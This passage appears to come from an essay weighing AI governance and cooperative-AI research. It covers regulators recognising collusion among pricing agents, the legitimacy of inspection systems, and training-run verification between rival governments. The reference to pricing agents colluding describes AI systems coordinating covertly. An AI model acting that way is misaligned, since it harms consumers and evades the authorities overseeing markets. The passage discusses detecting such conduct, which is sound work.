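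The governance graph lies somewhere in between. Sellers in real markets are companies, which competition authorities can already fine. A regulator could use the research to recognize collusion among pricing agents, or to require marketplaces to record evidence of it. No authority has similar power over the United States and China, and a better graph would not create one.

Even a technically sound arrangement fails if people stop accepting it. Trivedi and colleagues observe that markets and courts work only while participants see them as legitimate, and that people who see them as illegitimate will resist or bypass them. This is a reason to fund diplomats, lawyers and people who can explain an agreement to the public, as well as engineers. The need for legitimacy also limits how much of this work can wait for aligned AI, because citizens may not trust an inspection system that AI designed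 without them, even if it works well.

Shulman's objection is therefore more useful for comparing projects within each field than for comparing the fields. A donor can ask who would use a project's result, and what it would let them do that they cannot do now. A device that checks training runs would be useful to two governments that want to stop but do not trust each other. It is hard to name anyone who would use many of the papers on teaching simulated agents to share.
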